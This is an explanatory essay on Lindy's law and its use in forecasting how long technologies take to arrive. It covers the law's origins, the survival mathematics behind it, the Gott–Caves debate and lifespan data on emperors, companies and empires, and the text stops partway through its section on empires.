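# Lindy's law and how long technologies take to arrive after they become physically possible

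## What Lindy's law says, and what counts as a technology arriving

Lindy's law, also called the Lindy effect, is the claim that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. In its strict form, the expected remaining life equals the age so far, so a book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for about forty more. The rule is meant for people who know only how long something has lasted and want to estimate how much longer it will last.

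Writers have asked that question about books, plays, careers and technologies, including technologies that nobody has yet managed to build. For technologies, the answer depends on what exactly is lasting and on the date from which we start counting, and the rule doesn't specify either.

### From television comedians to everything "non-perishable"

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where show-business people gathered to talk shop. Albert Goldman's article *Lindy's Law* (1964), in *The New Republic*, reported the regulars' theory that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure on the medium". The theory differs from the modern rule, although that phrase resembles it when read alone. Goldman explains that a comedian who takes a weekly or even a monthly programme has only a slight chance of surviving past his first season, while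 one who keeps to specials and guest spots may last into old age.

The idea seems to be that a comedian has a fixed stock of material. Someone with forty good routines gets through them in under a year at one a week, and in twenty years at two a year. On this view exposure uses up a career, and Goldman presumably meant "inversely". In *The Lindy Effect*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) doubts that Goldman or the regulars were describing the same principle that later took the name, and the advice about guest spots supports his view.

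Retellings have obscured the difference. The Daily Omnivore's *Lindy Effect* (2014) presents Goldman's sentence as relating "future career expectations" to "past exposure", which turns a warning about overexposure into a forecast from a track record. Taleb (2019), telling the story in a talk at Google, replaced the comedians with out-of-work Broadway actors who discussed plays.

The rule in its present sense dates from 1982, when the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed Goldman's title in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* and more or less reversed the content. Mandelbrot wrote that however long a person's list of collected works already is, "it will on the average continue for an equal additional amount". A researcher with twelve papers should on average write twelve more. If she stops at twelve, she has written half of the twenty-four expected, and the same proportion holds wherever she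 stops.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, widened the rule in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. He divided the world into perishable things, which have a natural upper limit to their lives, and non-perishable things, which do not. For a perishable thing each day of life shortens the time left. For a non-perishable thing each day may lengthen it. His example is the book in print for forty years: it can expect another forty, and if it survives ten of those it can then expect another fifty. (Taleb adds that every year survived "doubles" the additional life expectancy, which his own numbers contradict. Ten years of survival raised it from forty to fifty, a year for a year.)

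In Mandelbrot's version, the remaining life exactly equals the age so far. Taleb, in a footnote that Ord cites, treats that equality as a special case and claims only that remaining life grows with age. This broader claim is much easier to satisfy, and evidence for it is not evidence that something that has lasted forty years will last forty more, which is the kind of prediction that makes the rule attractive to forecasters.

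Taleb suggests that a thing must carry information, as a book or a recipe does, to count as non-perishable. Ord finds this neither necessary nor sufficient. Human bodies carry a genetic code that directs their own repair, but human lifespans do not follow Lindy's law. The lifespans of buildings do, although a building is no more informational than a body. Whether the law applies depends on how the chance of ending changes with age, which statisticians have a standard vocabulary to describe.

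### Hazard, survival and two kinds of average

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has not ended yet. Suppose 100 cafés open in the same month, and 20 close in the first year and 8 in the second. The hazard rate is 20 per cent in the first year and 10 per cent in the second, because 8 of the remaining 80 close. The survival function gives the share of the original cafés still open, which is 80 per cent after one year and 72 per cent after two.

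A falling hazard rate, like that of the cafés, is the simplest way to get the broad form of Lindy's law. A café that has survived its first year is less likely to close soon than one that opened this morning. An atom of a known radioactive isotope has a constant hazard rate, so its age doesn't help predict how long it has left. For human adults the hazard rate rises steeply with age, so the strict rule fails badly for people. It would predict another eighty years for a woman of eighty and another ten for a child of ten.

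The strict rule also involves an unstated choice between two averages, the mean and the median. If five plays run for 1, 2, 3, 10 and 84 weeks, the mean run is 20 weeks (the total divided by five) and the median is 3 weeks (the middle value). Both figures are correct, but a producer who relied on the mean and rented a theatre for 20 weeks would lose money on four of the five plays.

Mandelbrot's phrase "on the average" suggests the mean. Other writers use the median, so that something has an even chance of lasting as long again. Ord shows that the two versions cannot both hold at every age. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, his formulas give the forty-year-old book a one-in-four chance of lasting another forty years and an even chance of going out of print within about seventeen. If the median remaining life always equals the age, the book has a one-in-two chance of lasting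 another forty years. Both versions lead to a Pareto distribution, in which a few extreme survivors pull the mean far above the median.

Even in the best case, Lindy's law gives only probabilities. In *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé*, John D. Cook objects to the word "law" for that reason, since nothing new would ever survive if the old always outlived the new. He adds that the rule makes predictions only about things that are still around, so a programming language that was used for a long time and then died out doesn't refute it.

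### Persistence, absence and trend

People apply the rule to technology in three ways, and they often pass from one to another without remarking on it.

Taleb meant persistence, or how long an existing technology will stay in use. *Are things different?*, on Joho the Blog, quotes a passage from *Antifragile* in which he is going to meet friends at a restaurant. He says that tavernas have existed for at least 25 centuries, that his shoes hardly differ from those of a man who died in the Alps 5,300 years ago, and that he will eat with silverware, which he traces to Mesopotamia. He expects things that have lasted this long to remain in use for a long time.

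Lindy's law is stranger when applied to the absence of something. It is then supposed to predict how long a pending technology, one that people want or have described but nobody has built, will stay missing. Scott Alexander reasons this way in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that because nine years had passed since the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, the next advance of that size should take about nine more.

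The third use estimates how long a trend will keep its present course. Another of Alexander's essays that month, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies the rule to the rapid improvement of AI systems. Taking 2019 as the trend's start, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, he estimates that it will continue for about seven more years. He illustrates the rule with a walker who knows nothing about geysers and finds one with a sign giving its last eruption as 100,000 years ago. An eruption within the hour would mean that the walker had arrived at the last moment of an enormous cycle, which is hard to believe. If the last eruption had been ten minutes ago, one within the hour would be quite likely. The best median guess for the remaining wait is the time since the last eruption.

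Alexander's vivid geyser example concerns an absence (no eruption yet), but he uses it to support a conclusion about a trend. He also states the rule first as what happens "on average" and then as a median. The same arithmetic applies to absences and trends because it uses only the time that has passed without an event, whatever the event is, but there is less reason to trust it for an absence. Shoes have stayed in use because each generation found them worth making, and an absence has no comparable reason to last. People may be working hard to end it, in greater numbers each year and with better tools, in which case the hazard rate of arrival can rise as the wait grows longer. Alexander grants this for AI research and therefore treats the nine years as an upper bound.

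Within what looks like a single technology, such as lighting, the absence of a new form can also end while an older form persists. Electric light arrived in the nineteenth century, but shops still sell candles.

### Five dates in the life of a ballpoint pen

Measuring how long a technology stayed missing requires deciding when it arrived. That could be when someone first described it, when it became buildable, when someone built one that worked, when it became useful (good enough that people chose it for the job), or when it became widespread. The date it became buildable, called the feasibility date, is when people could have made a working example with the knowledge and tools of the time.

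The ballpoint pen passed these points decades apart. In 1888 the American inventor John J. Loud patented a pen with a rolling ball at its tip for marking rough surfaces such as wood and coarse wrapping paper, but it was no good for writing letters. In 1938 the Hungarian journalist László Bíró patented a ballpoint with a thicker ink that worked on ordinary paper. Ballpoints went on sale in New York in October 1945 at a luxury price, and the French firm Bic brought out its cheap Cristal in 1950.

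How long the ballpoint took to arrive depends on which events count as the start and the end. It took 50 years from Loud's patent to Bíró's, 57 from Loud's patent to sale in a New York shop, and 12 from Bíró's patent to a pen that almost anyone could afford. A historian who accepts a pen for wrapping paper as a working ballpoint could say it took no time at all, because Loud described and built his pen at the same time. These answers don't conflict, but they measure different intervals, so it would be misleading to compare one invention's time between patents with another's time from patent to affordable product.

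Patents, newspapers and sales figures record the four dates other than feasibility, but someone has to judge when a technology became feasible, because that depends on what people could have done but did not. Jason Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, offers two tests. An invention will not happen if it is technically impossible or if it has no market. The light bulb had to wait for the science of electromagnetism, and antibiotics for the germ theory of disease. The aeroplane, in an example from Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight.

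That last piece summarizes work by the writer Brian Potter, who estimated when each of 166 inventions "could have been invented", using one generous date and one strict one. It concludes that most useful technologies appear fairly soon after they become possible. This conclusion covers only the feasibility gap, the years between the feasibility date and the actual invention. There can still be a long wait between a technology's first description and its feasibility, and another after the first working model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks treats the time from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption as a separate time scale.

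A forecast from Lindy's law for a missing technology depends heavily on the starting date. A forecaster in 1937 might have wondered when a ballpoint pen suitable for writing letters would arrive. Counting from Loud's patent, the pen had been missing for 49 years, so the rule points to 1986. If the forecaster believed instead that the necessary metalworking and inks became available around 1920 (a date chosen only for illustration), the pen had been missing for 17 years, and the rule points to 1954. Bíró's patent came in 1938. One pen cannot test a statement about probabilities, but the two forecasts differ by 32 years only because they count from different dates.

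### Base rates and reference classes

Roots of Progress also argues that asking why an invention took so long is interesting only if it took abnormally long. Knowing what is normal requires looking at other inventions.

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened among comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. Suppose a historian collects 50 devices that inventors patented before they worked properly, and finds that 10 of them reached the shops within twenty years. The base rate is 20 per cent. Now suppose 5 of the 50 were writing instruments, and 3 of those reached the shops in that time. If the reference class is only writing instruments, the base rate for a new kind of pen is 60 per cent. No formula determines which class to use. The narrower class resembles the new pen more closely, but it contains only five cases, so a single different outcome would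 change the base rate by 20 percentage points.

Lindy's law, by contrast, needs only the age of the thing in question. It can therefore be used where no reference class exists, but it should give way once there is one, because it ignores everything except age. Ord regards the Lindy estimate as a good starting point for someone with little information, and perhaps the best available if they know only the thing's age. He expects other estimates to beat it as evidence comes in about how long similar things last. For example, Lindy's law would give an eighty-year-old woman another eighty years, while an estimate based on human mortality tables would be much lower.

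Such a table is harder to compile for technologies that have not arrived, because histories of invention mostly record things that people eventually invented. A reference class drawn from these histories leaves out the technologies people are still waiting for, including those with the longest waits, so a base rate taken from it will tend to underestimate the typical wait.

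## How age can predict remaining time: the mathematics

A mortality table lists the share of people who survive to each age, and from it we can estimate how long a fifty-year-old has left. If the survival function S(t) is the share that lasts beyond age t, something already aged a has a chance of S(t)/S(a) of lasting beyond t. For instance, a café from the earlier example that had lasted one year had a 72-in-80 chance of lasting two.

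Lindy's law replaces the table with an assumption about the shape of S. Several quite different processes produce roughly that shape, and in most of them the thing doesn't get sturdier with age.

### The two versions of the strict law

Only one family of curves makes remaining life a fixed multiple of age at every age. It is the Pareto distribution, whose survival function is

S(t) = (m/t)^α, for t ≥ m

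Here m is the shortest lifetime the curve allows, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly the share of survivors falls. When α is 1, half of the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age, and when α is 2, a quarter do. Dividing S(t) by S(a) cancels m and leaves (a/t)^α, so the chance of surviving from age a to age t depends only on the ratio between the two ages. If shops and monasteries had the same α, a 10-year-old shop would be as likely to reach 20 as a 1,000-year-old monastery would be to reach 2,000.

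Iddo Eliazar's *Lindy's Law* (2017) linked the rule to Pareto distributions. As Ord presents the result, if the mean remaining life is always p times the age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/p. Mandelbrot's version has p = 1, which gives α = 2. If the median remaining life is always q times the age, then α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q), so q = 1 gives α = 1. The two versions conflict because a single Pareto distribution can't have both exponents.

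The choice of α matters a good deal for something 10 years old. With α = 1, its chance of lasting beyond age 15 is 10/15, so it has a one-in-three chance of ending within five years. With α = 2, the chance of lasting beyond 15 is (10/15)², or 4/9, so the chance of ending within five years rises to five in nine. Inverting the same formula gives the percentiles. A fraction f of things aged a will have ended after a × [(1 − f)^(−1/α) − 1] more years.

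| Something 10 years old | α = 1 (median remaining life equals age) | α = 2 (mean remaining life equals age) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within 5 years | 33% | 56% |
| 25th percentile of remaining life | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 50th percentile (median) | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| 75th percentile | 30 years | 10 years |
| Mean remaining life | infinite | 10 years |

In the right-hand column the median is only 0.41 of the age, and the mean is as high as the 75th percentile.

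The infinite mean in the other column follows from Cook's formula for the mean total life of something that has survived to age k, which is ck/(c − 1), where c is the exponent α. At c = 2 the mean is 2k, and as c falls towards 1 it grows without limit. With α = 1, very long lives get rarer only as fast as they get longer, so each doubling of age (10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80) adds about 7 years to the mean remaining life of a ten-year-old thing, and there is no limit to the number of doublings. If everything that reached age 1,000 ended then, that mean would be about 46 years. With a cut-off at 10,000 it would be about 69. The median would be 10 years in both cases.

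Ord worries that such a mean depends almost entirely on durations far longer than any on record, which some unforeseen cause may cut short. The median and even the 90th percentile are much less sensitive to such a cutoff. That is a reason to prefer α = 1 as the meaning of the strict law, and to quote the median when using it.

### A falling hazard rate

The hazard rate of a Pareto distribution is α/t. With α = 1, something 10 years old has a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, and something 20 years old has a rate of 5 per cent. The strict law holds only if the hazard rate falls in exact inverse proportion to age. It also gives odd results for very new things, since a book published a week ago would have a median of one more week in print.

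The broad form of the law requires much weaker assumptions. Ord treats a constant hazard rate k, which gives the survival function e^(−kt), as the borderline. If the rate falls steadily, however slightly, survival declines more slowly than this exponential and expected remaining life increases with age. This case is familiar in reliability theory, the study of how long components last, and *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) uses the terms "negative ageing" and "beneficial ageing" for it.

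Something's hazard rate can fall because it is getting sturdier. For example, an institution may learn from each crisis and be better prepared for the next. Taleb gives this explanation in *Antifragile*, whose title is his word for things that gain from stress. If this were the only explanation, a long life would be good evidence of growing strength.

### A constant hazard rate that nobody knows

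In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the n days so far. The observed frequency of failure is 0/n, or zero, but n sunrises don't justify certainty that the sun will rise again.

Laplace imagined an urn containing black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next, and the first n are all white. Laplace assumed that, before the first draw, every proportion of black balls from none to all was equally likely. If the proportion of black balls is x, the chance of n whites in a row is (1 − x)^n, and averaging this over all values of x gives 1/(n + 1). The same formula gives 1/(n + 2) for n + 1 whites in a row. Dividing the second result by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that a run of n whites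 continues for one more draw. The chance that the next ball is black is therefore 1/(n + 2).

Under the rule of succession, after ten white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 12. After n whites, the chance of at least m more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so a run of ten has a chance of 11/22, or one half, of continuing for more than ten further draws. Ord points out that this is the median version of the strict law, counted in draws instead of years. Forecasters have since applied the rule of succession to the years that have passed without artificial general intelligence.

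The urn's contents don't change, so the chance of drawing a black ball is the same at the hundredth draw as at the first. But the observer's estimate of that chance falls with each white ball, because each one is a little more evidence that the urn holds few black ones.

Ord carries the argument over to continuous time. Let the hazard rate k be constant but unknown, with every value between zero and some maximum K equally likely. For any particular k the survival function is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values gives

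S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

Once Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible, leaving 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with α = 1. The effective hazard rate, meaning the rate that someone who doesn't know k should use, approaches 1/t. For example, a physicist watching a single atom of an unidentified isotope doesn't know k. If the atom has not decayed after an hour, very short-lived isotopes become unlikely, so the physicist should expect a longer wait than before, although the atom is no more stable than it was.

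### Populations in which the weak die first

The same arithmetic applies even when the failure rates are known, if the population mixes weak and strong members. Suppose a warehouse switches on 1,000 lamps. Half come from a bad batch, in which each lamp has a 50 per cent chance of failing in any year, and half from a good batch, in which the chance is 5 per cent. In the first year 250 bad lamps and 25 good ones fail, which is 27.5 per cent of the total. Each surviving lamp is as likely to fail in the second year as it was in the first, but the overall failure rate drops to 20.5 per cent because only 250 of the remaining 725 lamps are bad. The rate falls to about 8 per cent in the fifth year and just over 5 per cent in the tenth.

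If someone owned just one of these lamps and didn't know which batch it came from, their estimate of its failure rate would follow exactly the same path. Ord therefore distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which is a pattern in recorded lifespans, from an epistemic one, which is a pattern in what it is reasonable to expect. Records can confirm or refute the empirical effect, but they can't refute the epistemic one in the same way, because it follows from the observer's assumptions and evidence. It is more useful to ask whether those assumptions suit the case.

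Taleb sometimes gives the winnowing explanation too, saying that the technologies that were prone to ageing "are already dead". He also claims that the law holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. Ord says it need not. Radioactive isotopes taken together follow Lindy's law, but no single isotope does. If technologies behave the same way, the law might hold for machines in general but not for any single kind of machine.

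A record of lifespans often can't show whether old things have become sturdier or were sturdy all along. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) proves this for the part of mortality that declines after early life. Any hazard rate that falls smoothly enough (the condition is "complete monotonicity") can be read as selection among individuals that each have a constant risk of death. To tell the difference, Ord says, an observer would have to inspect individual objects closely or run repeated experiments on one of them. Neither is easy with technologies, since a technology's history can't be rerun.

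The members of a population may also start out identical and drift apart by luck. In a mechanism Taleb has proposed, each thing's health rises and falls at random, and its life ends if its health ever reaches a fixed minimum. A firm behaves in roughly this way if its cash reserve rises or falls each month on the toss of a coin and it closes when the money runs out. Its chance of losing money in any given month stays the same, but if it has lasted a long time, it has probably built up a large reserve, which will probably take a long time to run out.

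This random walk leads to a Pareto tail with α = 1/2, a very strong Lindy effect in which the median remaining life is three times the current age. Something ten years old would have an 18 per cent chance of ending within five years, a median remaining life of 30 years, and a one-in-four chance of lasting more than 150 more years.

### Getting weaker and still expecting longer

Ord's most surprising result is that things that wear out can still follow Lindy's law. Suppose a machine's hazard rate rises in proportion to its age, so that at twenty years it is twice as likely to break down in the coming month as it was at ten. Suppose also that nobody knows how steep the rise is, and that every steepness from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. The averaged survival curve then has a Pareto tail with α = 2, so in the long run the machine follows Mandelbrot's version of the strict law, and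 its expected remaining life grows with age.

The effective hazard rate halves when a machine's age doubles, because of two opposing effects. For any given steepness, doubling the age doubles the hazard rate. But a machine that has lasted twice as long probably has a hazard rate that rises slowly, so the observer's estimate of the steepness falls to a quarter of what it was. Together, the two effects multiply the effective hazard rate by 2 × 1/4 = 1/2.

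More generally, if the hazard rate grows as age to the power β and its scale is uncertain in the same way, the tail has α = β + 1. A hazard rate that grows with the square of age gives α = 3, and the median remaining life is then about 0.26 of the age. As β increases, the median remaining life becomes a smaller fraction of age, but it still grows with age. A long life is therefore poor evidence that something is gaining strength. Even an owner who knows that something is wearing out should expect it to last longer than a new one of unknown quality.

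Mixtures can also show the effect only temporarily. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) analyses a population in which some members have a constant hazard rate and the rest have a rising one. The population's hazard rate is the average across the members still alive, and for all parameter values it falls at first and eventually rises. Someone who recorded only the early years would conclude that the members get safer with age.

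The effect disappears altogether in the long run under two conditions. One is a hazard rate that rises exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Even if the scale is unknown, the survival curve eventually falls at a constant rate, and the median remaining life settles at the hazard rate's doubling time. If the hazard rate doubles every ten years, anything old has a median remaining life of about ten years, whatever its exact age. Ord thinks this may explain why human lifespans don't follow the law, without supposing a hard upper limit, because the human hazard rate rises exponentially in later life. Life tables also summarise millions of deaths, so they leave very little uncertainty for a person's age to reduce.

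The other condition is a known lower bound on the hazard rate. All the versions with an unknown rate depend on the possibility that the rate is arbitrarily close to zero. In the warehouse, the failure rate fell from 27.5 per cent to about 5 per cent and then stopped falling, because no lamp had a lower rate. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that a pending technology has at least a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year can never put the median remaining wait above about 14 years, even after a century of waiting. The forecast can keep growing with the wait only if the forecaster takes seriously the possibility that the technology will practically never arrive.

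### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the median version of the law without assuming anything about hazard rates. In the summer of 1969, he saw the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls wondering how long it would last and having no special knowledge of East–West relations to go on.

He treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's life, because he had not come to see it go up or come down. He therefore had a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of that life. If he was at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three quarters remained, so its future was three times as long as its past. If he was at the end, its future was a third as long as its past. He told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years. It came down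 twenty years later, in November 1989.

One success with a 50 per cent interval is very little evidence. Gott later checked his method against New York plays and world leaders. He published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle assumes that an observer's location is probably not special, and Gott extended it from places to times. The article uses a 95 per cent interval, in which the remaining time is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times that age. For a human species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

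In general, Gott's rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that something will last at least another Y times its present age. This is the Pareto curve with α = 1. For a ten-year-old thing, the 25th and 75th percentiles in the table above are 3.3 and 30 years, which are a third of its age and three times its age, as with the Wall. Gott never mentions Lindy's law, and Ord believes he himself was the first to make the mathematical connection explicit.

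Gott also has a Bayesian version of the argument, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them on evidence. A person who knows nothing about a thing's total lifetime T should give equal probability to each order of magnitude, such as 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. The probability density is then proportional to 1/T, which statisticians call a vague prior. Once the person learns that the thing is a years old, they can rule out every lifetime shorter than a. Gott then multiplies the density for each remaining lifetime by a further 1/T, because a random visitor is less likely to arrive in one particular year of a long life than of a short one. The density becomes proportional to 1/T², and the chance that the total lifetime exceeds t years is a/t.

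Gott's *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) illustrates this with a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in a foreign town of unknown size, where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards. The first tram he sees is number 100, and he wants to estimate how many there are. The vague prior gives an even chance that there are 200 or more trams, and a one-in-ten chance that there are 1,000 or more. Ord comments that Gott has in a sense produced a Lindy effect from nothing, and that the effect depends on having no information at all. Once the traveller learns anything about the sizes of towns, the answer changes and is generally no longer a Pareto curve.

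### Caves's objections

The physicist Carlton Caves read about Gott's rule in *The New Yorker* and was astonished that Gott presented it as universal, regardless of what else was known. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) tested the rule on cases with known answers. A guest at a woman's fiftieth birthday party who used the rule would give her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. For an atom that was excited 15 minutes ago and whose excited state lasts 20 minutes on average, the rule gives a one-in-five chance of staying excited for another hour, but the true chance is about one in twenty.

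His third case shows most clearly where the argument goes wrong. A prisoner knows that gas will fill his cell 30 minutes after his captors start a timer. They drug him, and when he wakes, the timer shows that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule gives him a two-in-three chance of at least ten more minutes, but he has exactly ten. If the timer were ticking but had no display, he could reasonably treat the moment he woke as a random point in the half hour. He can't do so once he has read the display, because he then knows how much of the half hour has passed.

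Caves makes the same criticism of the Berlin Wall forecast. A visitor who didn't know when the Wall went up could fairly say that he had a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of its life, but he couldn't turn that into a number of years. Gott knew that the Wall was eight years old. Caves says he should therefore have started with whatever he already believed about how long such a wall might last, ruled out durations under eight years, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. This is the S(t)/S(a) calculation again, and it doesn't use the assumption that Gott visited at a random moment.

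Caves argues that the Bayesian version also contains an error. Someone who comes across a thing in progress is more likely to have found a long-lived one, because long-lived things are around for more of the time. This multiplies the weight on each lifetime T by T, which exactly cancels the 1/T that Gott applied. Gott's rule therefore requires a starting density of 1/T² rather than 1/T. When Caves revisited the argument in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he called this prior "the only license for Gott's predictions". It is appropriate when someone can't identify any time scale connected with the thing, and he considers the rule the best bet available in that case.

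Gott accepts the cancellation for anyone who has real data on lifetimes, but not for someone who starts from the vague prior. If the typical scale is completely unknown, he argues, the prior stays just as vague after allowing for the fact that long-lived things are easier to come across. He says he uses this prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there isn't one. In support, he cites the philosophers Monton and Kierland, who imagine an astronaut on a planet of geysers, each with a clock showing how long it has been erupting. It seems right to forecast a shorter future for a geyser that started ten minutes ago than for one that started ten years ago.

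I don't think that the geysers decide the matter, since a mixed population would justify the same forecast without any appeal to random moments.

Gott and Caves reach the same 1/T² curve for a person who knows only something's age. In forecasting, their dispute is about how often anyone knows that little.

Caves thinks the strict form of Lindy's law rarely holds for human creations, because people, tastes and managements change within a generation or a lifetime. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it an even chance of publishing for another 123 years and a one-in-five chance of another 492. With a constant hazard rate and an average life of 60 years, those chances would be 13 per cent and 0.03 per cent. Caves also tries a hazard rate that keeps the 60-year scale but falls with age, so that the journal's prospects still improve as it gets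 older, and gets 30 per cent and 3 per cent. He doesn't insist on any of these figures, but they show that a forecaster can accept the broad form of Lindy's law and still think the strict form greatly overestimates the chance of surviving into the distant future.

Another of his examples concerns an absence, and so comes closer to the problem of missing technologies. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years. Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going at least another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 clubs had the same chance every year, the probability of so long a drought would be only 3.5 per cent. Caves doesn't claim that equal chances are the right model, since clubs differ, but players, owners and managers all change in far less than 99 years, and any of those changes might end the drought. (The Cubs won in 2016.)

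Caves also offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 Caves had a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department, including six dogs over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each of the six had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If Gott's rule was right, he would make an average profit of $3,000 on the six bets. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by the middle of 2008, so he would have lost every bet.

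Gott answered that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that his formula should be applied to all 24 dogs or to one picked at random. Caves agrees that the formula works in those cases, but replies that Gott's published forecasts, the ones that attract attention, are about particular things whose ages are known.

### Balanced but often inaccurate

Ord explains how both men can be right about the dogs. Suppose someone estimates once a year that a woman has as many years left as she has already lived, and she dies at 80. The estimates are too low until she turns 40 and too high afterward. The same split at the midpoint occurs for a person who dies at 30 or at 100, so across any whole population half the estimates are too low and half are too high. Ord therefore calls the Lindy estimate well calibrated, and this holds for any distribution of lifespans, even that of humans.

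Calibration in this sense doesn't measure the size of the errors. If everyone died at exactly 80, the Lindy estimate would be wrong by 40 years on average, while someone who knew the pattern would make no error. The true median remaining life at each age gives the smallest average error, but calculating it requires a survival curve. The Lindy estimate equals this median at every age only for the Pareto distribution with α = 1. Gott similarly concedes that estimates from actuarial records may be more accurate than his own, because they use more data.

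The balance also depends on taking the estimates at all ages. Caves's six old dogs were all in the second half of their lives, when the Lindy estimate is too high. For puppies, it would have been too low. Gott would not use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Technology forecasts often have the same problem, because people tend to ask how much longer an invention will take just after a prototype or a failure has put it in the news, which is not a random moment in the wait.

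## Whether things that have lasted go on lasting: records of lifespans

In his own tests, Gott tried to use a random moment by taking whatever was running on a fixed date, 27 May 1993, when *Nature* published his article. According to *How to Predict Everything*, he took every Broadway and off-Broadway show listed in *The New Yorker*, called each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and calculated a 95 per cent interval for the closing date. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 shows had closed by 2016, all inside their intervals.

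Gott did the same for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By 2007 he put the success rate at 94.55 per cent, with one case undecided, which works out at 295 out of 312. He had to assume that nobody still in office would serve past the age of 100.

These scores are good, but the test is easy, because the top of each interval is 1,521 times the bottom. The Genetic Genealogist, a blog, gives figures for two of the shows. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* was 24 days old, so the forecast would have been correct if the show had closed at any time from the next day to two and a half years later. It ran for another 765 days, 32 times its age at the forecast. *Miss Saigon* was 777 days old, and its interval stretched from 20 days to 83 years. It ran for another 2,803 days. Caves recalls that in 1996 Gott forecast, with 95 per cent confidence, that the Chicago White Sox would next win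 the World Series between 1999 and 5077. They had last won in 1917, and they won again in 2005.

A bigger problem than the width is that the method passes whether the hazard rate rises, falls or stays constant with age, for the same reason that the Lindy estimate is well calibrated for any distribution of lifespans. Ord notes that Gott once applied his intervals to the world's actuarial tables and found that 96 per cent of people should die inside them, although the human hazard rate rises steeply with age. If shows had a constant hazard rate and ran for 100 weeks on average, a show that had run for 10 weeks would have a 98 per cent chance of closing inside its interval, and one that had run for 100 weeks would have a 97 per cent chance. Finding out whether old shows have better prospects than new ones requires measuring the hazard rate at each age.

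### Emperors and companies

*Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood and two colleagues, analyzes how long Chinese emperors reigned from 221 BCE to 1911. Their reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor therefore had an even chance of reigning for about ten more years, whether he had just taken the throne or had already reigned for thirty years. Under Lindy's law, an emperor who had reigned for thirty years would have had an even chance of reigning for thirty more.

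*Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020), which covers only violent deaths, finds that a Roman emperor's risk was very high just after he took power, fell until his thirteenth year in power, and then rose rapidly.

Companies are more numerous and keep better records. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They measured each company's lifespan from when it first reported sales in a standard financial database to when it stopped. The hazard rate was roughly constant, so a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the coming year as one listed for ten. Estimates of the half-life ranged from 7.0 to 11.9 years, depending on the method. The lowest estimate excludes companies that outlived the study, which biases it downwards, and the team settled on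 about ten years.

Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. Combining mergers with other deaths could have distorted the result, but Daepp and colleagues found a roughly constant hazard rate for each group when they separated the two.

The constant rate fits less well for very young and very old companies. Fewer companies died in their first few years than it predicts, possibly because a newly listed company has just raised money. A constant rate of about 10 per cent a year would also leave only some 4,500 companies out of 100 million alive after a century, and none after two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years, so at least some must have a much lower hazard rate. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006.

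The starting date also matters, because a record that starts late can leave out an early fall in the hazard rate. Earlier studies of American manufacturing plants and of Argentinian and Irish newspapers found that new establishments close at higher rates than older ones, as the broad form of Lindy's law requires. Daepp's team measured lifespans from when companies joined the stock market, by which time many weak ones had already failed. The team acknowledges that this may select the more successful firms.

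### Empires, states and species

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. A constant hazard rate described their lifespans reasonably well, with a mean of about 220 years. Two curves with extra parameters fitted better, but he kept the simpler one because no tested theory justified the additions. With only 41 cases, a modest rise or fall in the hazard rate with age would be hard to detect.

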